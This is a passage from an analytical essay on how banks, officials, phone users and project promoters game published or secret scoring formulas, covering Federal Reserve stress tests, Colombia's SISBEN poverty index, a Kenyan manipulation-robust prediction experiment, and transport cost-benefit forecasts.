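Evidence from related rules supports Barr's view of how banks respond. International capital rules have long let large banks use their own models, with regulators' approval, to calculate some of their requirements. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the introduction of such a system in Germany, using data on individual loans. They found that banks systematically underreported the risk of loans under the new system, and did so more when they had more to gain. These loans defaulted more often than the banks' models had predicted. They also carried higher interest rates than comparable loans under the old rules, which suggests that loan officers recognized risks that the reported figures left out.

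Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found a similar pattern in banks' trading in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed only rarely, so anyone who later sees its results can count how often its losses exceeded that level. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, they did so substantially more often. A bank short of capital has the most to gain from a low estimate of risk. Underreporting was also more common when the whole financial system was under strain.

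Both studies are better evidence of manipulation than anything from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because they compare reported risk with actual outcomes and find larger gaps where the incentive was stronger. But the banks in these studies produced the estimates themselves. Much of what they did was closer to misreporting than to tuning, and it didn't require knowing a regulator's secret equations. The Fed runs its own models on data it specifies, so banks have fewer chances to skew the estimates. The studies establish that banks respond to the reward for a low risk figure, but they can't show how much manipulation publishing the Fed's models will add.

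### The $115 billion and the problem of one-sided comments

When the Fed published its models, it also proposed new versions of several of them. Barr's largest estimate is of the effect of these changes, not of gaming. He calculates that the new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. Higher projected capital would mean lower buffers.

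According to the Fed's proposal, a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset this gain. Barr doubts the offset will last. The revenue model uses the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, so banks will have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. When the Fed adopted the final rules, it was already seeking comments on a revised way to model part of this income. The $115 billion is therefore a fair measure of how much three of the models loosened, but a poor estimate of how much capital the banking system will lose.

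A further objection is that public comments could weaken the test even if all of them are correct. Banks have a reason to point out where a model exaggerates their losses and to keep quiet where it understates them. Suppose ten models each have an error of $1 billion, five too high and five too low, so the total is right. Banks report the five that are too high, and the Fed fixes them. Each of those five models is now more accurate, but the total understates losses by $5 billion.

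Academics, investors and campaign groups can comment too, and some of them want higher capital requirements. But banks have more money at stake and know their own loans better. The Fed could reduce the problem by checking whether the corrections it accepts mostly lower projected losses, and by doing its own search for errors that understate losses.

### Accuracy, due process and volatility

Supporters of publication argue that secret models can also be wrong, and that nobody outside the Fed could find the mistakes. Kupiec writes in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that "little is known about the accuracy" of regulators' models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate secret models could lead banks to misallocate resources on a costly scale. When the Fed froze the buffers, Bowman said that public feedback would let it "correct any deficiencies" in the models. The Fannie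 Mae and Freddie Mac test supports this argument only in part. Publishing the whole model later allowed Frame and colleagues to explain the test's failure in detail, but it did not prevent the model's parameters from going out of date.

Barr sees OFHEO's stress test as a warning about the Fed's new rules. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (February 2026), he says that public comment would cause the Fed's tests to stagnate and that the frozen buffers showed this "occurring today". One frozen year is weak evidence. The Fed was revising several models at the time, whereas OFHEO never changed its parameters while its rule was in force. The Fed is also much more powerful than OFHEO was. How quickly the Fed can change a model when a new kind of risk appears will be better evidence for or against Barr's prediction, since it must now answer substantive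 comments before making any material change.

Banks argue on grounds of due process that a rule determining how much capital they must hold should be open to comment like any other rule, even if secrecy would produce a better test. Barr answered in his September 2025 speech that banks already receive a lot of information and that full disclosure would be like "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The comparison with an ordinary exam is imperfect because a bank's requirement can cost it billions of dollars, but a bank that knows the test, like a student who knows the questions, has less reason to prepare for anything else.

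The two sides also disagree about volatility in capital requirements. If a bank's requirement jumps unpredictably each year, the bank has to keep spare capital or change its lending plans at short notice. The banks' associations say the new rules will allow more careful planning. Barr thinks the spare capital is useful because it protects the bank in a crisis, and he expects banks to hold less of it once they can predict the test. Banking Dive quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

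### When a secret model does more harm

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse the choice between secrecy and disclosure mathematically. In their theory, banks game the test if the model is revealed, but if it is hidden, fear of failing can make them avoid investments that would benefit society.

A simplified example shows how this works. A bank is considering a new type of business loan. It will gain $10 million if the regulator's model accepts the loans, and lose $30 million if the model rejects them and the bank has to raise capital in a hurry. If p is the chance of acceptance, lending pays only when

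10p ≥ 30(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 75 per cent. Suppose the possibilities are as follows.

| Case | Probability | Value to society if the bank lends |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts the loans, and they are sound | 50% | +$8 million |
| The model accepts the loans, but they are bad | 10% | −$20 million |
| The model rejects the loans | 40% | −$10 million |

If the model is secret, the bank sees a 60 per cent chance that it will accept the loans, and doesn't lend. Society gains nothing, although the loans would probably have been sound. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank lends whenever the model accepts the loans. The expected value to society is then 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 20, or $2 million, so publication is better.

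If bad loans cost society $50 million instead of $20 million, publication loses $1 million on average and secrecy is better. The gain from publication would also disappear if the bank used the published model to search for bad loans that the model accepts, and this doubled their probability to 20 per cent while sound loans stayed at 50 per cent.

Secrecy works worst when a bank has little to lose from failing the test. If rejection costs the bank only $10 million, it will lend whenever the chance of acceptance is above 50 per cent. It therefore goes ahead without knowing the model, and society loses $2 million on average. Publishing the model would at least steer this bank away from loans the model rejects. This fits Leitner and Williams's result that some disclosure may be best when banks have a high appetite for risk, or when a shortage of capital does little damage.

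A regulator can also keep the model secret and make the test easier, which gives cautious banks the confidence to lend. Leitner and Williams show that this can prevent underinvestment, but that some disclosure may still be better. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they find that complete secrecy is a mistake if a regulator who can set the pass mark is uncertain enough about the banks. The best policy is often partial disclosure. Under some conditions it is a cut-off rule, in which what the regulator reveals depends only on whether its model falls above or below a threshold.

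The theory explains each side's concern in the Fed's dispute, but settling it requires measurements. Barr's macro hedges are an example of gaming, but there is no published total. The banks' supporters would need to show how many worthwhile loans banks turned down because they couldn't predict the test. That is even harder, because nobody keeps records of loans a bank never considered.

### Separating the test from the requirement

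Barr would rather remove the reward for doing well on the tests. In his September 2025 speech, he proposes that the Fed keep running stress tests and publishing each bank's results, but stop using them to calculate the buffer. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 per cent. The largest would need more, probably through a requirement linked to their trading risks. The Fed could then keep its models secret, change them quickly and test several scenarios a year.

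The banks' main lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, called the plan "poor policy and not consistent with the law". Christopher Appel, a former Fed official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets, has since supported a similar idea. He wants the Fed to use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set capital requirements.

Barr acknowledges that a fixed buffer would fit each bank's risks less closely, so he would let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases. Banks could also still adjust their balance sheets to suit the fixed rules. The risk weights are a very simple published model, and a bank can lower its requirement by choosing the riskiest assets within each category. The stress test is meant to catch some of that extra risk, but under Barr's plan its results usually would not automatically raise the bank's requirement.

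## Poverty scores in Colombia and an experiment in Kenya

The Federal Reserve published its stress-test models too recently for anyone to know how banks will respond. Studies of households in Colombia and phone users in Kenya come closer to showing what changes when people learn a formula. The Colombian government explained its poverty index to local officials a few years into a survey of households, and economists later compared scores from before and after the explanation. In Kenya, researchers picked people at random, showed some the formula that would set their pay, and hid it from the others.

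### How Colombia scored households

In the early 1990s Colombia created an index called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection", to direct more of its social spending to the poor. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighborhoods and asked roughly two dozen questions that counted towards the index, covering each family's home and utilities, make-up, income and schooling. A computer program weighted the answers and added them up to give each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100.

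Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance, the main use of the index until 2002. Later the government also used the index for other programs, such as housing improvements and food for the elderly.

The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself. The mayor's staff therefore handled the data that determined which voters got benefits.

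### What changed after officials learned the formula

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover studied interview records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in towns and cities. They found no clear break in the scores at 47 in the early years. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more scores fell at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

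To find out at what stage the cheating took place, Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most of the results matched the recorded scores, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers, not the scores themselves. However, four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce. Another municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk had handled all of these interviews.

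Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national household survey. Interviewers saw 91 per cent of the 415,000 after 1997.

This was misreporting rather than tuning, because the families' records changed but their circumstances did not. An inspector who visited the homes could have caught it.

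Camacho and Conover estimate that officials or others lowered the scores of about three million people between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and the estimate far exceeds the 415,000 suspicious records. They also accept that some of these people may have been in real need, in which case the false answers corrected a mistake in the index.

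### Elections and rival explanations

Local politicians had used the survey to win votes even before they knew the formula. At first, many people believed an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1997. After 1998 these surges disappeared and the bunching began. The published article's abstract, reproduced in Hamilton College's *Conover Publishes Paper*, describes the timing of interviews as "strategic" and the later changes to scores as "corrupt".

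If politicians were behind the cheating, there should be more of it where votes mattered more. Camacho and Conover measured the break at 47 in the six months before the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003. The break was 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous mayoral race had been one standard deviation closer. They found no such link in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. The effect is modest, and it doesn't rule out cheating by interviewers or families. The break was slightly smaller in places with more community organizations or newspaper readers, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence.

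Other explanations for the unusual number of scores just under 47 fit the data less well. Camacho and Conover worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47, so the formula alone does not explain the pattern. The 1999 recession made many families poorer, but it is an unlikely cause because the scores also showed no break when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody had a reason to cheat. Better targeting of the poor by municipalities does not explain it either, since the mix of neighborhoods they visited hardly changed.

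It is harder to say how much of the cheating was due to disclosure. Over the same years, the public was learning that benefits depended on the score and not on the interview, which gave politicians a new reason to lower scores. Officials already had the program that calculated the scores, so they could have tried different answers without seeing the formula. The timing makes the pamphlet the most likely trigger, but some of the later growth in bunching probably came from wider knowledge of the threshold.

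In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept the scoring formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy did not end the cheating. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found manipulation by individuals in the second survey. Households don't need to know the weights to guess which answers make them look poor. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, describe a study from Indonesia, where a census asked people whether they owned a flat-screen television. The question alone led people to underreport ownership by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey.

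### Paying people to use their phones like the rich

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. The lenders keep their formulas secret, but people can still work them out. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report of a fraudster who tested one lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its formula and took $30,000 in a day.

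Their experiment imitated such a lender. In Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners installed an app that recorded data such as their calls, texts and battery use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what a formula predicted about them. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other messages offered rewards for, for example, using a phone as an intelligent person would. The researchers knew the right answers from an initial survey and test and from each person's first week of phone use.

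Some participants learned only the target and the maximum payment. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with a calculator for trying out different behavior. In one example from an online appendix to the paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment started at 200 shillings and fell by 1 for every 10 texts sent and by another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening. It rose by 5 for every 10 calls made.

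The participants could not give false answers, as the Colombian officials did, because the app recorded their behavior. But it was still tuning when someone made extra calls for the money, because the calls did not make them any richer.

When the target was high income, people who saw the standard formula made about 14 more calls a week than usual and sent about 17 fewer texts. The formula rewarded both changes. People who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, which would have lowered their pay. None of these four estimates is precise enough to rule out no change. The pattern is clearer across all the formulas, where behavior moved in the rewarded direction in 75 per cent of the estimates for people who saw the formula and 38 per cent for those who didn't. Apparently people were poor at guessing how a rich or intelligent person uses a phone. Secrecy therefore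 protected these formulas more than it could protect a poverty index, because anyone can guess that owning a television counts against them.

### A formula that allows for manipulation

The researchers compared two kinds of formula. The standard kind uses weights chosen to best predict an outcome, such as income, from the way people normally use their phones. The other kind uses weights chosen to predict best after people have responded to them.

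The first step is to measure how hard each behavior is to change. Björkegren and colleagues recorded people's phone use in weeks with no incentive, then paid them in other weeks for a single behavior chosen at random, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. Each extra US cent per text brought about 25 more texts a week, though with a wide margin of error. An extra cent for each different person called during working hours added only half a person. Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behavior, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

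The second step is to predict how people will respond to any set of weights. Suppose that changing a behavior by an amount a costs a person ½ca² in effort, where c is high for behaviors that are hard to change. If the formula pays w for each unit, the person gains wa. The last bit of change costs ca, so it is worth going on until ca = w. A person whose natural level is x will therefore move to

x + w/c.

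The third step is to replace the natural levels in the formula with these predicted ones and search for the weights that give the smallest errors.

In an invented example, an agency wants to adjust each person's payment by 3x₁ + 2x₂ dollars, where x₁ and x₂ are the person's natural levels of texting and calling, measured in standard deviations from the average. The two levels are unrelated. Half the people never manipulate anything. For the other half, c is 1 for texts and 10 for calls.

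With weights of 3 and 2, the formula would be exactly right if nobody manipulated it. But the manipulators raise their texting by 3 and their calling by 0.2, so the agency overpays them by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.2, or $9.40. The agency can deduct the average overpayment of $4.70 from everyone, but then it underpays the half who don't manipulate by $4.70 and still overpays the manipulators by $4.70. The table compares this with other choices. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

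| Formula | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Deduction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 2 | none | $6.65 |
| Standard with deduction | 3 | 2 | $4.70 | $4.70 |
| Texts left out | 0 | 2 | $0.20 | $3.01 |
| Texts given less weight | 2 | 2 | $2.20 | $2.42 |
| Best weights | 1.4 | 1.8 | $1.14 | $1.98 |

Leaving texts out is better than giving them full weight, but it loses information. The best formula gives texts a little under half of their original weight. It also slightly reduces the weight on calls, because even calls can change.

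### Why the lower weight is hard to keep

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain in theoretical work why a deduction isn't enough. If everyone manipulated by the same amount, the agency could subtract it and lose nothing. But when people differ in their ability to manipulate, a high figure may come from someone who really texts a lot or from someone who is good at gaming, and the agency can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik call such information "muddled". Their remedy is to give manipulable data less weight than seems justified and, according to the summary in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), to commit to this in advance.

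The commitment matters because the lower weight will look like a mistake. Suppose the agency in the example uses the best weights, collects a year of data and fits a standard formula to that data. People have manipulated only a little, so texts look fairly reliable, and the new formula raises the weight on texts from 1.4 to about 1.9. If people didn't change their behavior, the typical error would fall from $1.98 to $1.86. But the higher weight leads them to manipulate more, and the error rises to $2.31 even if the agency also updates the deduction.

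Lenders and other firms commonly refit their formulas as behavior changes. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how badly refitting can perform. Each new formula fitted the latest data well but predicted poorly once people responded to it. The average squared error swung between about 1,500 and 4,200 over the first few rounds, compared with about 7 for the formula that allowed for manipulation. Refitting did much better in simulations based on the Kenyan data, where it performed almost as well as the method that allowed for manipulation after about four rounds, then got somewhat worse.

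### Accuracy with and without disclosure

In the final weeks of the experiment, the researchers paid people using both kinds of formula. The table gives the typical gap between what a formula paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the targets.

| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Allowing for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

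Showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23 per cent. If an agency moved from a hidden standard formula to a published one that accounted for manipulation, its error would rise by 9.3 per cent, although the plausible range is about 1 to 18 per cent. The title of the 2020 version called the method "manipulation-proof", but "robust", used in the newer title, is more accurate because publishing the formula still increased the error somewhat.

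Random assignment makes this better evidence on disclosure than the Colombian records, but the experiment has limits. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 appendix that they favored targets for which the two kinds of formula differed, and that such targets may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the new formula's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in income, so no formula could do much better than paying everyone the same. Participants also had less than a week to respond to each challenge, whereas a bank can study a published model for years.

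The researchers' model greatly overestimated the harm from publishing the standard formula. It predicted a typical error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the formula that accounted for manipulation, the prediction of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. An agency that relied on such a model might have kept its existing formula secret to avoid damage that mostly would not have happened.

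Experiments to measure the costs of manipulation are expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, using the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

A poverty index like SISBEN would be a good place to try the method, because a government can visit a sample of homes to find out how poor the families really are. The method would be much harder to apply to budget scores in Congress. CBO seldom learns a law's true effect, and a drafter can invent a provision that no earlier bill contained, so nobody could have measured how hard it is to add.

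### Effort that gains nothing

Comparing errors leaves out what people spend on manipulation. Charles Goodhart returned to his own law in the 2023 paper with Christopher Hennessy, which analyses a case where everyone is equally good at manipulating and the statistician knows what it costs them. The statistician can then correct the formula so that it predicts as well as if nobody had manipulated anything, but people still manipulate and bear the cost.

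The example with texts and calls shows why, assuming everyone in it can manipulate. With weights of 3 and 2, each person gains $9.40 by changing their behavior, and the agency deducts $9.40 from everybody, so all the payments are right. But each person also spends effort worth $4.70 on the extra texts and calls. Someone who stopped would save that effort but lose $9.40, because the deduction would still apply. Everyone therefore keeps manipulating, even though nobody ends up with a larger payment.

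Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink the weights less than a planner who also counts the effort wasted on manipulation. They also find that the right correction depends on what determines the cost of manipulation. If adding a given amount to a figure costs the same whatever the figure's size, a flat deduction is enough. If the cost depends on the percentage change, as it may when companies inflate their accounts, the weights themselves have to be smaller.

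Averaging several models reduces the waste. Spending on manipulation rises with the square of a behavior's weight, so people spend more in response to one large weight than to two weights half its size. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one puts a weight of 4 on texts and ignores calls, while the other does the reverse, and c is 1 for both behaviors. Under either model alone, each person spends $8 on manipulation. The average of the two models has a weight of 2 on each behavior, so each person spends $2 on texts and $2 on calls, half as much in total. The saving is larger when the models differ more, and is zero when they are identical. Averaging also removes the option of submitting only the most favorable of several models, because all of them count towards the score.

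## Cost and traffic forecasts for roads and railways

Transport forecasts are fairly easy to check, because once a railway opens its owners know what it cost and can count the passengers. Researchers have checked the forecasts for hundreds of projects and found that railways usually cost more than forecast and carry fewer people. Some accuse promoters of lying to get projects approved, while others point out that honest forecasts could produce much the same pattern.

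### What goes into a benefit-cost ratio

The usual score for a transport project is its benefit-cost ratio. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, defines it as

benefit-cost ratio = present value of benefits / present value of costs.

Suppose a new railway costs £1 billion, all spent at the start. Commuters make 20 million trips a year on it and save 15 minutes each time. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) gives the official value of a commuter's time as £16 an hour, so the time saved is worth £80 million a year. The standard period for infrastructure is 60 years, and the official discount rate is 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years and 3 per cent for the next 30. The benefits then have a present value of £2.03 billion, and the ratio of benefits to cost is 2.03.

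| Change in the inputs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.03 |
| A fifth fewer passengers | 1.62 |
| Construction costs a fifth more | 1.69 |
| Half the trips are for leisure, at £7 an hour | 1.46 |
| Discount rate of 3 per cent throughout | 2.21 |

The government sets the discount rate and the value of time, but the promoter usually supplies the forecasts of traffic and construction cost, so these forecasts offer the most room to improve the ratio of benefits to costs. The Green Book asks officials to work out "switching values", which show how wrong an input would have to be to change the conclusion. Here traffic could fall 51 per cent short of the forecast before the costs exceeded the benefits.

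The benefit-cost ratio also depends on whether officials count harm as a cost or subtract it from the benefits. Suppose a road has benefits of £200 million, costs of £100 million and £20 million of damage from extra carbon emissions. Its ratio is 1.67 under the first method and 1.80 under the second, although the net gain is £80 million either way.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-known comparisons of forecasts with outcomes come from the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion, and compares each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. On average, railways cost 45 per cent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more. Costs exceeded the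 estimate in 86 per cent of projects.

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005) compared first-year traffic with forecasts for 27 rail and 183 road projects. Rail traffic was 51 per cent below forecast on average, or 40 per cent if two exceptional German lines are included. Road traffic was 9.5 per cent above forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were too high or too low by more than 20 per cent.

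If the invented railway had the average rail overrun and the 51 per cent shortfall in passengers, its ratio would fall from 2.03 to 0.68.

Promoters object that an estimate made before detailed design is bound to be rough, and that projects change. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, gained fences and safer crossings that were not in the original plan. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that politicians base their decision on the early estimate. They add that some promoters leave out safety and environmental costs at first because this makes the project more likely to survive.

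### The case that promoters lie

Cost estimates had been too low by similar amounts for 70 years, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues think incentives explain this better than honest technical error or excessive optimism. They argue that honest errors would have included overestimates too and shrunk as methods improved, and that a whole profession should have learnt from over-optimistic estimates in that time. Incentives to underestimate arise, for instance, when American cities compete for limited federal transit grants, because a city that submits an honest estimate may lose to one that submits a flattering one.

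Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. Many told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's forecast costs and raised its forecast passenger numbers for a local elected official.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports similar interviews in Britain. A local transport planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians the budget is too low when high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another interviewee said, "It's all about passing the test."

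Most of this was misreporting rather than tuning. Leaving safety features out of the first design and adding them after approval is closer to tuning.

The interviews are the best evidence of intent, but they cover few projects, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying best explains the underestimates, though they concede that they have not given final proof. Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to honest optimism after discussions with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2022) attributes the underestimates to both strategic misrepresentation and optimism bias.

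### The same pattern from honest forecasts

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that one-sided errors don't prove dishonesty, because the optimizer's curse can produce them even if the forecasts for all candidate projects are right on average. This requires only that the forecasts have some influence on which projects are chosen. The curse could also explain why the bias lasted for 70 years, provided that forecasts stayed about as noisy and competition between projects about as strong.

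To see how large the effect could be, they used 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the best forecast ratios of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the chosen projects had average cost overruns and benefit overestimates of about 15 per cent. With a standard deviation of 50 per cent, these rose to around 30 per cent. When competition was stronger, with only one project in ten chosen and a standard deviation of 40 per cent, forecast costs were almost 40 per cent too low and forecast benefits almost 30 per cent too high.

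Selection could therefore account for the average overrun on roads and much of the overrun on railways. It accounts less well for the shortfall in rail passengers, because a shortfall of 51 per cent means the forecast was about twice the actual traffic, a much bigger error than in these simulations. Noisier forecasts or fiercer competition would narrow the gap between the simulated and actual errors, but optimism or deception could explain more of the error here than in the cost forecasts.

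On average, roads had more traffic than forecast, although under both theories, lying and selection, they should have had less. Part of the explanation is that Danish forecasters assumed the fall in driving after the oil crises of the 1970s would last, and by the later 1980s their forecasts were far too low.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that costs overrun less on roads than on railways because American states get most of their highway money by formula, while railways have to win votes and grants. This fits a selection effect as well as it fits the theory that promoters lie when they have to compete. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a stricter cut-off for choosing projects increases the bias in the chosen projects' forecasts, even when every forecaster is honest.

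Flyvbjerg calls the result of choosing projects whose value has been overstated "survival of the un-fittest", and argues that cost-benefit analyses with errors this large are strongly misleading. That is too strong as an argument against using them to choose projects, because in the Swedish simulations the chosen projects were still much better on average than projects picked at random, even with very noisy forecasts.

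### Data that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare forecasts with actual outcomes for all candidate projects, including the rejected ones. If the forecasts were honest and free of optimism, the errors would average about zero across all of them. Such data don't exist, because rejected projects are not built and so have no actual costs or traffic to compare with the forecasts.

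Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that uses only completed projects. If errors are added to true values, selection should produce larger overestimates for projects that turn out worse. They don't run this test, and it might not distinguish selection from lying. Promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate, so lying could produce the same pattern.

A more useful test would be for a transport ministry to pay independent engineers for a second estimate of the cost of every candidate project, or a random sample, before anyone chose between them. If promoters' figures were consistently lower for the same projects, selection could not explain the gap, just as it could not explain why drug companies and academics disagreed about the same drug. The gap could still come from optimism rather than lying, so researchers would also need to interview many more forecasters about what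 they had known.

In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) follows 292 Swedish investments through the national plans of 2010 to 2022. Estimated costs rose by 28 per cent on average for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next. From the final go-ahead to completion, costs rose by only about 7 per cent. The costs of most projects changed little, but a minority became far more expensive.

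The profession doesn't seem to lower every estimate by a similar amount, though some promoters may have done so. The records begin when a project enters the plan, so they omit candidates that were never included. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, accepts that political and psychological biases exist but says it is unclear how much they contribute to overruns.

### Cheaper railways in Sweden

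Wanting a better ratio can also lead planners to design a better project. Eliasson and Lundberg (*Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, 2010) studied how Swedish officials put together the 2010–2021 plan. Sweden scores a project by subtracting all costs from its benefits and dividing the result by the investment cost, so a project that breaks even scores zero.

The 479 candidates with a full analysis scored 0.41 on average. The 90 that the government had already picked averaged 0.45, barely better than a random selection. Many of these 90 were already under way or had been in earlier plans. The projects that the road and rail agencies then added averaged 0.91. Bondemark, Sundbergh and colleagues (2020) found that cost-benefit results also influenced planners' choices for the 2018–2029 plan, but most other parts of the appraisal did not. A regional office that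 wanted a railway therefore had a reason to care about the railway's score.

When the Rail Administration asked its regions for their priorities, the list came to three or four times the expected budget. The regions then looked for cheaper ways to solve the same problems. Catherine Kotake, a planner there, recalled that the smaller schemes had "almost the same benefits but to a considerably lower cost".

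Suppose a line has benefits of 150 and costs of 100, for a score of 0.5. A plainer version with benefits of 140 and costs of 70 scores 1.0, and raises the net benefit from 50 to 70. This is a real improvement rather than tuning, as long as the cheaper line actually costs 70.

The evidence that this happened is thin. Kotake described it as an "impression", and Eliasson and Lundberg give no before-and-after figures. The small budget might have forced the regions to economise even without a model. Eliasson and Lundberg had also chaired the committee that developed the appraisal methods, so they had some stake in finding those methods useful. The savings were also only forecasts. *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden's Transport Sector*, a review of Swedish practice, names underestimated construction costs as a main concern, so some of the savings may have disappeared later.

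The road planners' experience gives the idea some support. The Road Administration had used cost-benefit analysis for much longer, and one of its planners said that staff in its regions knew from the start what a cost-effective design looked like.

There is also little sign that anyone aimed for a pass mark. Kotake said the planners mainly wanted to avoid including too many projects with scores below zero, which gave promoters a reason to aim just above zero. But 25 per cent of the candidates scored between −0.5 and 0, and only 38 per cent scored between 0 and 1, a range twice as wide. A small cluster just above zero might not show up in ranges this broad.

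### Correcting forecasts with past overruns

Flyvbjerg's main technical remedy is reference-class forecasting, which builds on Kahneman's work. Planners collect similar completed projects, measure how far each exceeded its estimate, and use that distribution to set a correction, called an uplift, for the new estimate. For British railways, Flyvbjerg gives an uplift of 40 per cent for a government that accepts an even chance of an overrun, and 68 per cent for one that accepts only a 10 per cent chance. The 40 per cent uplift would reduce the invented railway's ratio from 2.03 to 1.45.

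Planners first used the method in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. It raised the cost estimate from £320 million to £357 million if they accepted a 50 per cent chance of an overrun, or to £400 million if they accepted a 20 per cent chance. These increases are smaller than the standard uplifts, probably because the £320 million already included an allowance for risk.

The Green Book now requires officials to correct for optimism, preferably based on their own organisation's past errors. They can reduce the correction later if they show they have prevented particular risks. This is sensible, but it gives promoters a new opportunity to argue for a smaller correction. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that subjective reductions can bring the optimism back.

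A promoter can also anticipate the uplift by submitting a lower estimate. For example, an estimate of £714 million becomes £1 billion after an uplift of 40 per cent. Flyvbjerg recommends the method mainly for managers who want accurate forecasts. Where managers don't want them, he calls for more accountability and suggests prosecuting forecasters in the worst cases.

Later evidence is encouraging but narrow. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park which found that overruns fell in Britain after the government introduced reference-class forecasting, and Norwegian studies which found that outside checks on early estimates reduced overruns sharply. But a smaller overrun may only mean that the estimate was higher. It doesn't show that railways became cheaper or that ministers chose better ones to build.

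A uniform uplift can't improve the choice of projects when a government funds a fixed number of them. If every cost rises by 40 per cent, every benefit-cost ratio falls by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. Different uplifts for rail and road can change how rail projects rank against road projects, but not the ranking within each group.

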